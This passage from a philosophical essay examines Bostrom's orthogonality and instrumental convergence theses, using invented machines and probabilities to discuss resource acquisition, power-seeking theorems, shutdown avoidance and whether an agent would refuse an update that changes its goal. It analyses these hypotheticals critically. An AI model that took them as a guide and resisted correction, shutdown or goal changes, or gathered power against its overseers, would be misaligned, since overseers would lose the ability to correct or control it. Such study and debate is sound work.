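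Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", not full rationality. Some philosophers expect more than this skill of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares in the usual way about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a future Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he prefers, for example by finding a surgeon who operates on Tuesdays without anaesthetic.

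The instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents will do. Bostrom holds that there are several things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can go on working toward its goal.
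- Goal-content integrity, or goal preservation: an agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to act on them later. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this item.)
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- Resource acquisition: an agent can put matter, energy and computing power to almost any use.

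None of these subgoals is useful to every agent. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself and digests part of its brain. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or whose rivals have already taken everything within reach. But Bostrom thinks a superintelligent agent without rivals could have reason to gather resources without limit, even if its goal seemed modest. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

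The two theses are more worrying together than separately. If Bostrom is right, a highly intelligent machine could have no goal except making paperclips, and it would still have reasons to acquire resources that people need and to remove anyone who might switch it off.

### What the low-brow view supplies

The low-brow view fits the orthogonality thesis well. If agents as such simply pursue what they want, nothing in the nature of agency rules out wanting paperclips above everything else. But this doesn't prove the thesis, because something other than the nature of agency, such as the way minds have to learn, might keep highly intelligent agents from having certain goals.

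The low-brow view also supplies one premise of the argument for convergence, that agents are disposed to take what they believe to be the means to whatever they want. A highly intelligent agent, in Bostrom's sense, will usually have correct beliefs about means, so it will tend to choose means that work. But neither the low-brow view nor the definition of intelligence implies that the same means serve most wants. That depends on what the wants are and what the world is like.

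Suppose an engineer has four machines in a workshop, each with one final goal. Each machine can start work at once or spend the morning gathering money, tools and computing time first. The invented numbers below are its chances of success:

| Final goal | Starting at once | Gathering resources first | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making a batch of paperclips | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Proving some theorems | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
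| Finishing a job by noon | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Saving a forest | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

Three of the machines will gather resources, and the one with the deadline will start on its task at once instead. If we meet one of the four and don't know which, the probability that it will gather resources is three quarters. If the engineer had built nine machines with deadlines and one of each other kind, only three of the twelve would gather resources, and the probability would drop to one quarter, even though all twelve would be equally good at taking means to their ends.

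Changing the world can have the same effect as changing the goals. If the workshop already had plenty of wire and tools, the paperclip machine might gain nothing by gathering more. Or a neighbour might notice the gathering and shut the project down. If the chance of that were one in five, the theorem prover's chance of success after gathering would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, so it would do better to start at once. The paperclip machine would still gather if the risk were below about 43%, and the forest machine if it were below 62.5%.

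So the machine with the best end would take the greatest risk to get resources. This result depends on the numbers chosen here, but it illustrates the general point about convergence that resources are useful for many good ends as well as bad or pointless ones. Someone who wants to cure malaria also needs money and a long life.

### Three readings of the high-brow view

The claim that agents aim at the good has three readings, and two of them are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. On one, agents must see something good in what they pursue, and a paperclip maximiser can see something good in paperclips, as a miser does in coins. On the other, goals ought to meet a certain standard, and the machine can pursue paperclips very well even if they fall short of it. Smith's argument about ideal agents doesn't rule out such a machine either.

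The third reading does threaten orthogonality. If all agents, simply by being agents, share one substantive end, such as the flourishing of rational beings, then no agent can have paperclips as its only final goal. But this end would make much difference only if it were the right kind and strong enough. Velleman's aim of behaving in a way that makes sense to oneself would do little to constrain a machine that understood exactly why it was making paperclips. And a machine with a faint concern for people and an overwhelming desire for paperclips would behave much like one that wanted only paperclips.

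A high-brow constitutivist could say that a machine without the shared end isn't an agent at all. But Bostrom allows that the orthogonality thesis might hold even for systems so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs and desires. He suggests calling such a system an "optimization process". It could still harm passengers by melting down the railway for wire, even if it isn't an agent.

*Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to the third reading. It holds that if there are objective moral truths, and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, then the AI will align with those truths whether or not its designers want it to. But it also points out that moral agents can break moral laws, and that we can praise and blame people only because they can break them. Such an AI could presumably break them too. Moral agency would ensure good behaviour only if every moral agent also had a dominant desire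 to do what is right, which critics of high-brow constitutivism deny.

Convergence can hold under all three readings. An agent that aimed at the Good could do more good with more knowledge and money, and would usually do less if someone destroyed it. Good ends may even make unlimited resources more attractive, since there is nearly always somebody else to help.

The exception is when the means would be wrong. Suppose the forest machine could raise its chance from 0.3 to 0.8 only by seizing a farmer's land. If it wants to act rightly, and seizing the land is wrong even to save a forest, it won't seize the land. It would still have reasons to acquire resources, and could accept the land if it were offered as a gift, but the high-brow view would limit how it acquired them. That limit depends on what the good is. If the right act is always the one that produces the most benefit, seizing the land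 could be right when the forest is worth much more than the farm.

### Whether a machine with pointless ends is intelligent

Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include the ability to tell which goals are worth having, and someone could object that this makes the orthogonality thesis too easy to defend. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however efficient it is.

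Wright and Sparks start from what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which designers specify an objective and the machine optimises for it. Russell argues that people rarely specify what they want precisely enough to avoid harmful results, and compares the problem to the story of King Midas. He proposes that machines should instead try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it. Such a machine has an incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement, but they object that people sometimes want things that aren't good. They would like machines to judge for themselves which ends are good and respond to the reasons for adopting them.

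This use of the word "intelligent" has some merit. People can step back from their goals and ask whether those goals are sensible, and a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in every kind of thinking. A machine that could prove any theorem but never wonder whether the world needed another trillion paperclips would seem to lack an ability that ordinary people have.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) agrees that such a machine lacks something, but calls it wisdom. It treats intelligence as the ability to work out how to achieve a given goal, and wisdom as the ability to judge whether the goal deserves to be pursued. This choice of words makes little difference to the orthogonality thesis, which is about the narrower ability. Wright and Sparks also seem to need something like the thesis, because if skill at planning automatically brought good ends, researchers would not need to design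 machines that respond to reasons for having ends.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong prefers the word "efficiency" to "intelligence", and defines it as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situation. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would come to follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would come to perform the same task. Armstrong borrows an online commentator's question about how well a chess computer would have to play before it started feeding the hungry.

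A change of words can't settle whether efficiency and goals are independent, and Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if we take it literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient could hardly remain efficient. An agent would also make no progress if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was. He therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

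Armstrong supports this version by arguing that anyone who denied it would have to believe that, for some such goal, a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive couldn't design an efficient system to pursue it. They would also have to believe that neither training nor evolution could produce one. Some of his arguments describe how to build such a system. In the most persuasive, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took various actions. We could connect it to a system of ordinary human ability that wanted paperclips. This system would ask which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, and then choose that one. Together they would make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Someone who denied that this is possible would have to say either that nobody could build the oracle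 or that it wouldn't answer questions from a system with that goal.

These arguments make it hard to believe there is any simple goal an intelligent agent couldn't have. They are much less useful for predicting which goals the machines people actually build will have, and Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for those machines.

### Whether learning brings values with it

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. But a hawk and a mouse have both learned what they need to know, and the hawk still wants to catch the mouse while the mouse wants to escape. The argument shows at most that an evolved mind will have some values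 of its own. Bostrom had already allowed that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it had evolved, but he doubted that an artificial mind would have to care about any of them.

Railton makes a more specific suggestion in a 2020 passage that Dung quotes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If there is such a connection, highly intelligent machines might normally acquire ethical sensitivity as they learned, and removing it might damage their other abilities. This is compatible with his view that being an agent does not require aiming at the good, because it concerns how minds develop, not what makes something an agent.

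Dung replies that being able to recognise what is right is different from wanting to do it. A superintelligence might write better papers on ethics than any human being and still not care about their conclusions. It might also be able to reconsider its final goal but have no motive to change it, since a machine that wants paperclips will normally expect fewer of them if it starts wanting something else. One objection is that people do revise their final goals. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive to breathe, which nobody gives up after reflection, and adds that machines may differ from people here.

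This reply works if Railton is talking only about understanding. It is weaker if learning to notice ethically relevant features involves coming to care about them, as it often seems to in children, because the machine would then acquire the motive along with the ability. Whether machines learn this way is an empirical question, so we can't answer it from the definition of agency.

Olle Häggström has constructed an argument from moral knowledge to moral motivation. Suppose there are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe, and people can know them. A superintelligence would then know them too. Suppose also that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, a view known as moral internalism. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Both views have support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020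 survey that Dung cites, about 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and about 41% toward internalism, though he notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung thinks this argument misunderstands internalism. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. They can say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, though Dung remarks that this isn't comforting.

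Häggström could reply that a machine which can't make genuine moral judgements doesn't know all there is to know, and so isn't fully superintelligent. But a machine could be dangerous without being superintelligent in that sense. Bostrom anticipates this when he says that an agent could be excellent at instrumental reasoning while lacking some faculty needed to understand moral facts.

Dung thinks a successful objection would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. Constitutivist claims about belief don't show this. Like the miser who tests his coins, a machine can respond perfectly to evidence about where to find wire and still have no final goal except making paperclips.

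Machine learning offers some evidence that a system's abilities do not determine its goals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise reward under a rule its designers choose, and Dung observes that designers can train a system to be very good at satisfying almost any such rule. Some systems rewarded for points in a video game learned to move in circles forever, collecting points without playing as the designers intended. If the reward counts as the system's goal, these systems were very skilled at pursuing a silly goal. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the broader abilities a superintelligence would need, or of systems trained in other ways.

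### What counts as promoting a goal

Even if a machine can want almost anything, it won't necessarily have reason to seize resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and asks what "promotes" means.

It is natural to say that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, but we need a baseline to compare that probability with. Sharadin describes a man, Artie, who will get a job if he does nothing and won't get it if he does anything. Doing nothing is obviously how Artie should pursue the job, but it can't raise his chance of getting it above what that chance would be if he did nothing.

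We can't tell whether Artie is pursuing a goal by comparing his chance of achieving it after he acts with his chance just before. Suppose he now has the job and wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will decide to publish regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure. There is a 10% chance that he will publish sporadically, which would give him a 75% chance, and a 2% chance that he will publish nothing, which would leave him with almost none. His overall chance before he decides is about 91%. If he publishes sporadically, it falls to 75%, so the comparison would count him as working against his own goal, even though publishing now and then is a perfectly good way of trying to get tenure.

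Sharadin's solution is to compare actions. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons then become comparative too, which matters for Bostrom's argument. Sharadin imagines telling someone that, almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people. This sounds terrible until we learn that he has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison. We should worry about Brett only if those are likely to be his only options.

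In the same way, almost any agent has a reason to gather extreme amounts of resources rather than none. That would be dangerous only if the agent couldn't settle for a moderate amount. A reason to gather extreme rather than moderate amounts would be much more alarming, but Sharadin thinks many goals don't provide one. If he wants to buy a stick of gum, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and if he wants to belong to the middle class, having a million would make that harder.

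One reply draws on Bostrom's example of the machine with 32 paperclips. A machine that wanted a stick of gum could use a fortune to check that it had really bought one, and if getting the fortune took no effort and carried no risk, even a tiny gain in certainty would be a reason to get it. Sharadin's best answer is that pursuing a fortune is difficult and can go badly wrong, so he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. This answer applies even to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources are always useful. The disagreement is therefore partly about how easily a superintelligence could get resources. Bostrom expects it to be very easy once a machine can send out probes that copy themselves.

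Sharadin also says that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know nothing about a machine's goals. But engineers don't choose goals at random, and an investor is more likely to pay for a machine that keeps increasing profits than for one that buys a single stick of gum.

On the other account of promotion that Sharadin considers, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the goal describes. Each grain of sand that an agent counts brings it closer to a complete count, but acquiring a warehouse doesn't. This account blocks the argument for gathering resources, but it does so too easily. Buying a textbook is plainly a way of pursuing Nora's goal of passing anatomy, yet it doesn't in itself make the world any more like one in which she has passed. For this kind of reason, defenders of the account usually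 combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question about alternatives.

### Agents with random goals

If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we could treat them as random and ask what such an agent would probably do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases a superintelligent agent with random desires toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later.

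Simple cases show how this can happen. Suppose an agent must choose between one certain outcome and two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two other outcomes. If we assign each of the five outcomes a random value between 0 and 1, the certain outcome will be the best choice about 38% of the time, not a third of the time as we might expect. This is because the value of a coin toss is the average of two values, and an average is less likely to be very high. Or suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can choose between two. The agent's favourite outcome will be behind the second door two times in three.

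A bias in Gallow's sense is only a probability higher than it would be if every choice were equally likely. So a bias toward keeping options open doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep them open, let alone that it will do so whatever the consequences. Gallow doesn't think power-seeking is among the convergent goals. Eliminating human beings might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

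The weak point in this approach is that Gallow's agents have random desires, so we can't infer from an agent's desire about one outcome what it wants among similar outcomes. Real goals have more structure. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. Resources are useful largely because of this kind of structure, so it isn't surprising if they look less useful without it.

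Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He also considers agents with random goals, and assumes that they maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

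In the simplest case, the agent gains options and loses none. For example, a machine that can make only nails or paperclips might get a tool that also lets it make staples. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that adds options like this. It isn't certain to, because it may have no use for staples. But if the extra power improves its position in every direction, as money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to prefer having that power and will accept at least some risk to get it. The paperclip machine in the workshop accepted such a risk when it put up with the danger from the neighbour.

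Most real choices involve giving something up, and in those cases we often can't predict anything from Tarsney's result. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of a sixth. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will choose the first position, because the second leaves a one in six chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that cares about getting just one of the outcomes will choose the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what both agents will do. Tarsney proves that this problem is general, so no complete ranking of positions by power can be a convergent goal unless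 we know more about how agents get their goals.

He thinks his results are most useful for agents that might gain nearly absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, she can do at least as well with the power to bring about any outcome at will as she could in any other position. If future machines have a good chance of gaining such power, many will find it tempting. But if they have to live among others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power may do them more harm than good.

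Tarsney admits that an agent could be averse to seeking power as such, but if we know nothing about its goals, we have no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction. A high-brow constitutivist might hope to supply that reason by showing that every agent has some desire not to dominate others. Of the arguments for high-brow views, Smith's comes closest to showing this, but it concerns only what ideal agents would want.

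### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the claim that power would be useful to an agent is different from the claim that the agent will seek it, though people often move from the first to the second. Thorstad adds that predictions of catastrophe require a third claim, that it is likely that many intelligent agents will pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

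Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The paperclip machine in the workshop could have a similar concern. Suppose it could gather resources only by stealing from the neighbour, which would raise its chance of success by 0.3, and it counts theft as a loss equal to 0.5 of the value of making its paperclips. It won't steal, because the loss is greater than the expected gain. If it cared only a tenth as much about theft, it would steal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that both machines are possible, but not which one we are more likely to meet.

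An agent that takes effective means to whatever it wants will balance all its wants against each other, and some of them may count against a means such as seeking power. This is the best reply to the idea that the low-brow view makes power-seeking inevitable.

Thorstad also criticises a well-known 2021 theorem about power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem compares the options an agent can reach from different positions when we shuffle the rewards among the possible states. In a simplified version, a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one state, or enter a room where it can choose among three. If we shuffle the rewards, the best state will be in the room three times out of four. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

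Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, which the machine can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If there are ten of these, the best of the thirteen states will be in Dreamland about 77% of the time. By the same reasoning, most machines would choose to count sheep forever. If this seems absurd, it must be because the ten ways of counting sheep are too similar for a sensible agent to value them very differently. But then we can't learn much about what machines will do just by counting states.

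He adds that shuffling an agent's values doesn't explain how it acquired its actual values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but it isn't just luck that he isn't one. Likewise, machines acquire their goals in training, which may make some goals much more likely than others.

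His evidence that training will go well enough is weaker. He accepts that it sometimes goes wrong, as when a system that lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks that language models understand instructions too well for such mistakes to become catastrophic. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave good moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but Dung distinguishes knowing what is right from wanting to do it, and what a system says it would do is limited evidence of what it will do when it has a task to finish.

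### Ends that come from outside

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's distinction between living things and artefacts. For Aristotle, an oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on because a carpenter gave it that end, which isn't in the nature of the wood. Fourie thinks AI systems are artefacts in this sense, and that their ends come from the people who design, train and use them.

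On views like Boyle and Lavin's, a rational creature aims at its good because of its nature. If machines have no such nature, then even someone who accepts such a view for human beings can't use it to predict what a machine will pursue. The low-brow view can accommodate Fourie's machines more easily, because on that view it doesn't matter where an agent's ends come from.

Imposing an end also brings requirements that nobody chose separately. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. A builder needs bricks and beams to make a house, and a bed must be stable and roughly flat. Similarly, Fourie argues that if designers reward a system for planning far ahead and then put it to work where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though nobody told it to. He distinguishes such structural subgoals from accidental ones, which arise when training, users and circumstances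 combine in ways nobody foresaw.

The word "necessity" fits beams better than most of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. In the workshop, the paperclip machine could still succeed four times in ten without gathering any resources, so they were useful to it but not necessary. Fourie's claim that the subgoals depend on the end, the environment and the time available is better supported. He concludes that we should expect to manage them rather than remove them like faults in a program, and he suggests, among other things, shortening the period over which a system plans. That would work for a machine with a job to finish by noon, but saving a forest can take decades, and a machine that planned only a few hours ahead would be little use for that.

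## The agent that could give up its goal

A machine that needs decades to save a forest also has to keep wanting to save it. If it loses interest after five years, it will use its money and tools for something else. That is why Bostrom includes goal preservation in his list of subgoals, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the same explanation.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, sets out the argument using an agent with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected score, and it could rewrite the function if it wanted to. If it cares only about maximising its present score, and is intelligent enough to see that an action would change the function, it will never choose that action. Both conditions are needed, because an agent that also cares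 about something else may have a reason to change the function, and one that can't foresee the effect may change it by accident.

Suppose that on Monday evening a machine has enough wire for 100 paperclips and wants to make them all. An engineer offers it a software update that will remove this want overnight. If the machine refuses, it will make all 100. If it accepts, it will make 10 before the update takes effect, and on Tuesday it will leave the rest of the wire unused and play chess.

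Taking the pill is a poor choice by the standard of what the machine wants on Monday, because it results in 90 fewer paperclips. But the machine isn't frustrated on Tuesday, because it has no interest in the wire and has chess to play.

### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can give up its goal like this without being instrumentally irrational. Their argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons.

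The machine is means-irrational only if, at some time, it has a goal and fails to take a means that the goal requires. On Monday it has the goal of making paperclips, and it may be making them as fast as it can. On Tuesday it does nothing to produce paperclips, but it no longer wants any, and a chess player isn't irrational for failing to make paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that the machine is never means-irrational.

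Ends-rationality doesn't give us a reason to expect machines to preserve their goals. People who expect this usually also accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so they can't assume that a machine chooses its ends for good reasons. Southan adds that ends-rationality would only make goals less secure, since an agent that assessed its ends might find them worthless and drop them.

Southan agrees that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational. Southan claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational, and doesn't predict that any machine will take the pill.

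The wide form of the instrumental principle seems to support this claim, because it lets people escape incoherence by giving up an end. If Nora is allowed to give up her anatomy exam, it is hard to see why the machine wouldn't be allowed to give up paperclips.

But Nora's incoherence ends as soon as she drops the exam, because her intention ends too. The machine's pill takes all night to work. When the machine reaches for it, it still intends to make 100 paperclips, believes that it will make them only if it wants to tomorrow, and doesn't intend to go on wanting to. The wide form forbids this combination. The machine could avoid it by giving up its goal immediately, but then it wouldn't need the pill.

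### Whether the mistake comes earlier

Southan, Ward and Semler call a complaint of this kind the delay objection. A critic in the online discussion of their article raises it using a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will wake up on the second without the goal. She paints all day and never presses the button. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she wants a blue wall and is refusing something she needs to get one.

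They reply that a goal is a special sort of means. It is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they think means-rationality allows you to ensure that you will fail at a goal you will no longer have by then, because you will never have failed at a goal while you had it.

The critic answers that they have confused failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it, when either can easily happen without the other. Marian isn't irrational if she paints the wall and rain washes the paint off overnight, though she fails to achieve her goal. If she never buys any paint and a neighbour paints the wall as a surprise, she gets what she wanted despite being irrational.

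Their reply would also excuse some agents who defeat their own purposes. Suppose a dying woman wants her grandson to go to university and has saved the money for it. If she burns the money tonight, he will miss his place next autumn, when she will be dead and will want nothing. She too will never have failed at a goal while she had it. Yet if she still wants him to go when she lights the match, she is plainly defeating her own purpose. Southan, Ward and Semler can say that their exception covers only cases in which the missing means is the goal itself, whereas here it is money. But their reason for the exception is that the failure comes after the agent has stopped having the goal, and that is just as true of her.

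The argument works better for some wants than for others. Someone who wants a glass of water because he is thirsty might be just as happy with a pill that stopped the thirst. A father who wants his daughter to be safe would be horrified by a pill that stopped him caring whether she was. He wants her to be safe, not just to be rid of an unsatisfied want, and he can see that the pill would do nothing for her. The timing problem would describe the paperclip machine well if its want were like thirst. If its want is like the father's, the machine's future indifference won't make the missing paperclips any more acceptable to it on Monday.

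### Counting the failures

The same disagreement came up over another of the article's examples. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. She gives up the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. A critic suggested describing her goal as minimizing the number of times someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. On that description, giving up the goal leads to one such failure and keeping it leads to none, so on Monday she should keep it. Southan replied that she fails zero times either way, because declining cake isn't a failure at *her* goal once she has abandoned it.

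So the two sides are counting different things. We can see how much this matters by giving the pill to three machines that each try to do something slightly different:

| What the machine tries to do | If it refuses the pill | If it takes the pill | Its choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave as little wire unused as possible | 0 pieces left | 90 pieces left | Refuses |
| Leave as little wire unused as possible while it wants paperclips | 0 pieces left | 0 pieces left | Doesn't mind |
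| Satisfy whatever it wants at the time | Satisfied if the wire doesn't jam | Satisfied if it wins at chess | Whichever want is easier to satisfy |

Let V₀ be the machine's present way of scoring states of the world, Vₜ its way of scoring them on day t, and sₜ the state of the world on that day. The machine in the top row maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ) over all the days to come, so it scores the whole future by what it wants now. The machine in the bottom row maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), so it would favour taking a pill that made it want only to sit still, because that want is easy to satisfy.

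Most people who talk about a paperclip maximiser mean the machine in the top row. The machine in the middle row is possible, but it seems to care more about keeping a clean record than about paperclips.

Some critics concluded that the timing problem affects only myopic agents, which care only about how many paperclips exist now. Such an agent has no reason to refuse the pill, but it would have a reason to refuse as soon as it planned another step ahead. Southan denies that the argument has anything to do with myopia or is about any particular utility function, and says that critics should look instead at what it is to have a goal.

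### What it takes to have a goal

Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Another critic thinks the article leaves out part of this idea. If an employee tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but he doesn't care whether it ever gets finished, he is lying or at least exaggerating. An agent with a goal normally has mechanisms that steer its decisions toward whatever it expects will achieve the goal. Whether to take the pill is one of those decisions, so the same mechanisms should steer the agent away from taking it.

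In the discussion, Southan asked one critic whether keeping a goal is part of what it means to have one. This is a constitutivist question about goals rather than agents. If the answer is an unqualified yes, the problem of error comes back, because anyone who deliberately gave up a goal would turn out never to have had it. But a smoker who takes medicine to get rid of his craving certainly had the craving.

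The critic wanted only the weaker claim that some goals are like this. A low-brow constitutivist can say that having a goal involves a general disposition to protect it, just as Nora's intention to pass involved a general disposition to study. That disposition may fail or give way to other wants, so an agent can have a goal and still take the pill or change its mind. This view also explains why a machine that wanted only paperclips would be making a mistake, by its own standard on Monday evening, if it took the pill.

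Korsgaard's view of willing an end gives goals more protection. On that view, a machine that swallowed the pill on a whim would treat its goal as having no authority over what it does tomorrow. But her appeal to the unity of the agent doesn't explain why the machine must keep this particular goal, just as it didn't explain why Nora must keep hers.

Southan has a better case against anyone who thinks the machine's goal gives it a reason to refuse. Defenders of goal preservation often mention Gandhi, who would surely refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Southan replies that Gandhi believes killing is wrong, and someone with that belief may have a reason not to become a killer. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold for every intelligent agent whether or not there are moral truths, so its defenders can't rely on reasons of that kind. An egoist who cares only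 about his own pleasure might have a different reason, since giving up that goal could make his life worse, but a machine may have no well-being.

The machine would still lose 90 paperclips by taking the pill. That gives it a reason to refuse if wanting something gives an agent some reason to pursue it, which is the principle the Radio Man example threatens. If that principle is false, the machine can satisfy the instrumental principle by forgetting about paperclips, just as Radio Man can forget about the radio instead of fetching a ladder.

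That would be a real result about reasons, but it would barely weaken Bostrom's prediction. We can expect Radio Man to fetch the ladder even if he has no reason to. A machine that chooses whatever leads to more paperclips will choose 100 over 10, whether or not anyone could criticise it for choosing 10. The timing problem shows at most that rationality doesn't require the refusal, and Bostrom only needs the refusal to be likely.

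### When changing a goal serves it

On the low-brow view, agents as such act on what they want. Taking a pill is an action, so if the machine takes the pill on purpose, something it already wants must give it a reason to. The wants it will have on Tuesday can't give it that reason unless it cares on Monday about satisfying them.

Still, agents don't protect every want they have. The smoker takes his medicine because he wants to live longer, or because he is tired of standing outside in the rain. If the paperclip machine also had a strong wish to find out what chess was like, it might take the pill to satisfy that wish. Only an agent with a single final goal has no independent want that could give it a reason to give that goal up.

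Even that agent may have reason to change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that other agents may respond to an agent's goals. For example, an agent might want to alter its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be readier to deal with it. Suppose a supplier who can inspect the machine's goals will lend it wire for another 60 paperclips, but only if it cares about paying its debts for their own sake. A machine that cared only about paperclips would keep the wire and never pay. Repaying the loan will use up wire for 20 paperclips. If the machine takes a pill that makes it care about debts, it can end up with 140 paperclips instead of 100. It will then have a second final goal, acquired for the sake of the first.

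A want can also fade without anyone choosing to get rid of it. A man who collected stamps as a boy finds at thirty that the albums bore him. He never decided to stop caring, so there is no decision to criticise, and his present indifference is no more irrational than anybody else's. The same would be true of the machine if a memory fault erased its want overnight. On Tuesday it would be like a machine that had taken the pill, with the same 10 paperclips and the same interest in chess. Southan, Ward and Semler are right that nothing is wrong with either machine on Tuesday, but only the one that took the pill made a choice on Monday.

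If the machine can see the fault coming, it does have a choice to make. Suppose the want has a one in ten chance of fading tonight. The machine can then expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10, or 91 paperclips. A repair that removed the risk would be worth up to 9 paperclips to it. If the repair used up enough wire for 15, the machine would do better to skip it and risk losing the goal. One critic of the timing problem said that failing to plan against losing a goal is irrational, but that is true only when the plan saves more than it uses up.

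These cases suggest that goal preservation is like Bostrom's other subgoals. An agent will often want to keep its goals, and will sometimes make sacrifices to keep them, but only as far as keeping them gets it more of what it wants. Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased toward keeping the desires they have, but this result also allows for exceptions.

### An agent that asks whether its goal is worth having

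An agent that aims at the good could ask whether the other 90 paperclips are worth making, a question the low-brow machine has no occasion to ask. If nobody needs them and the wire could mend a fence, the agent may have reason to take the pill. Raz's point about the would-be murderer, that adopting a goal doesn't create a reason, applies to keeping goals as well as to pursuing them. If making paperclips is worthless, the machine has no reason to continue just because it has been trying to make them.

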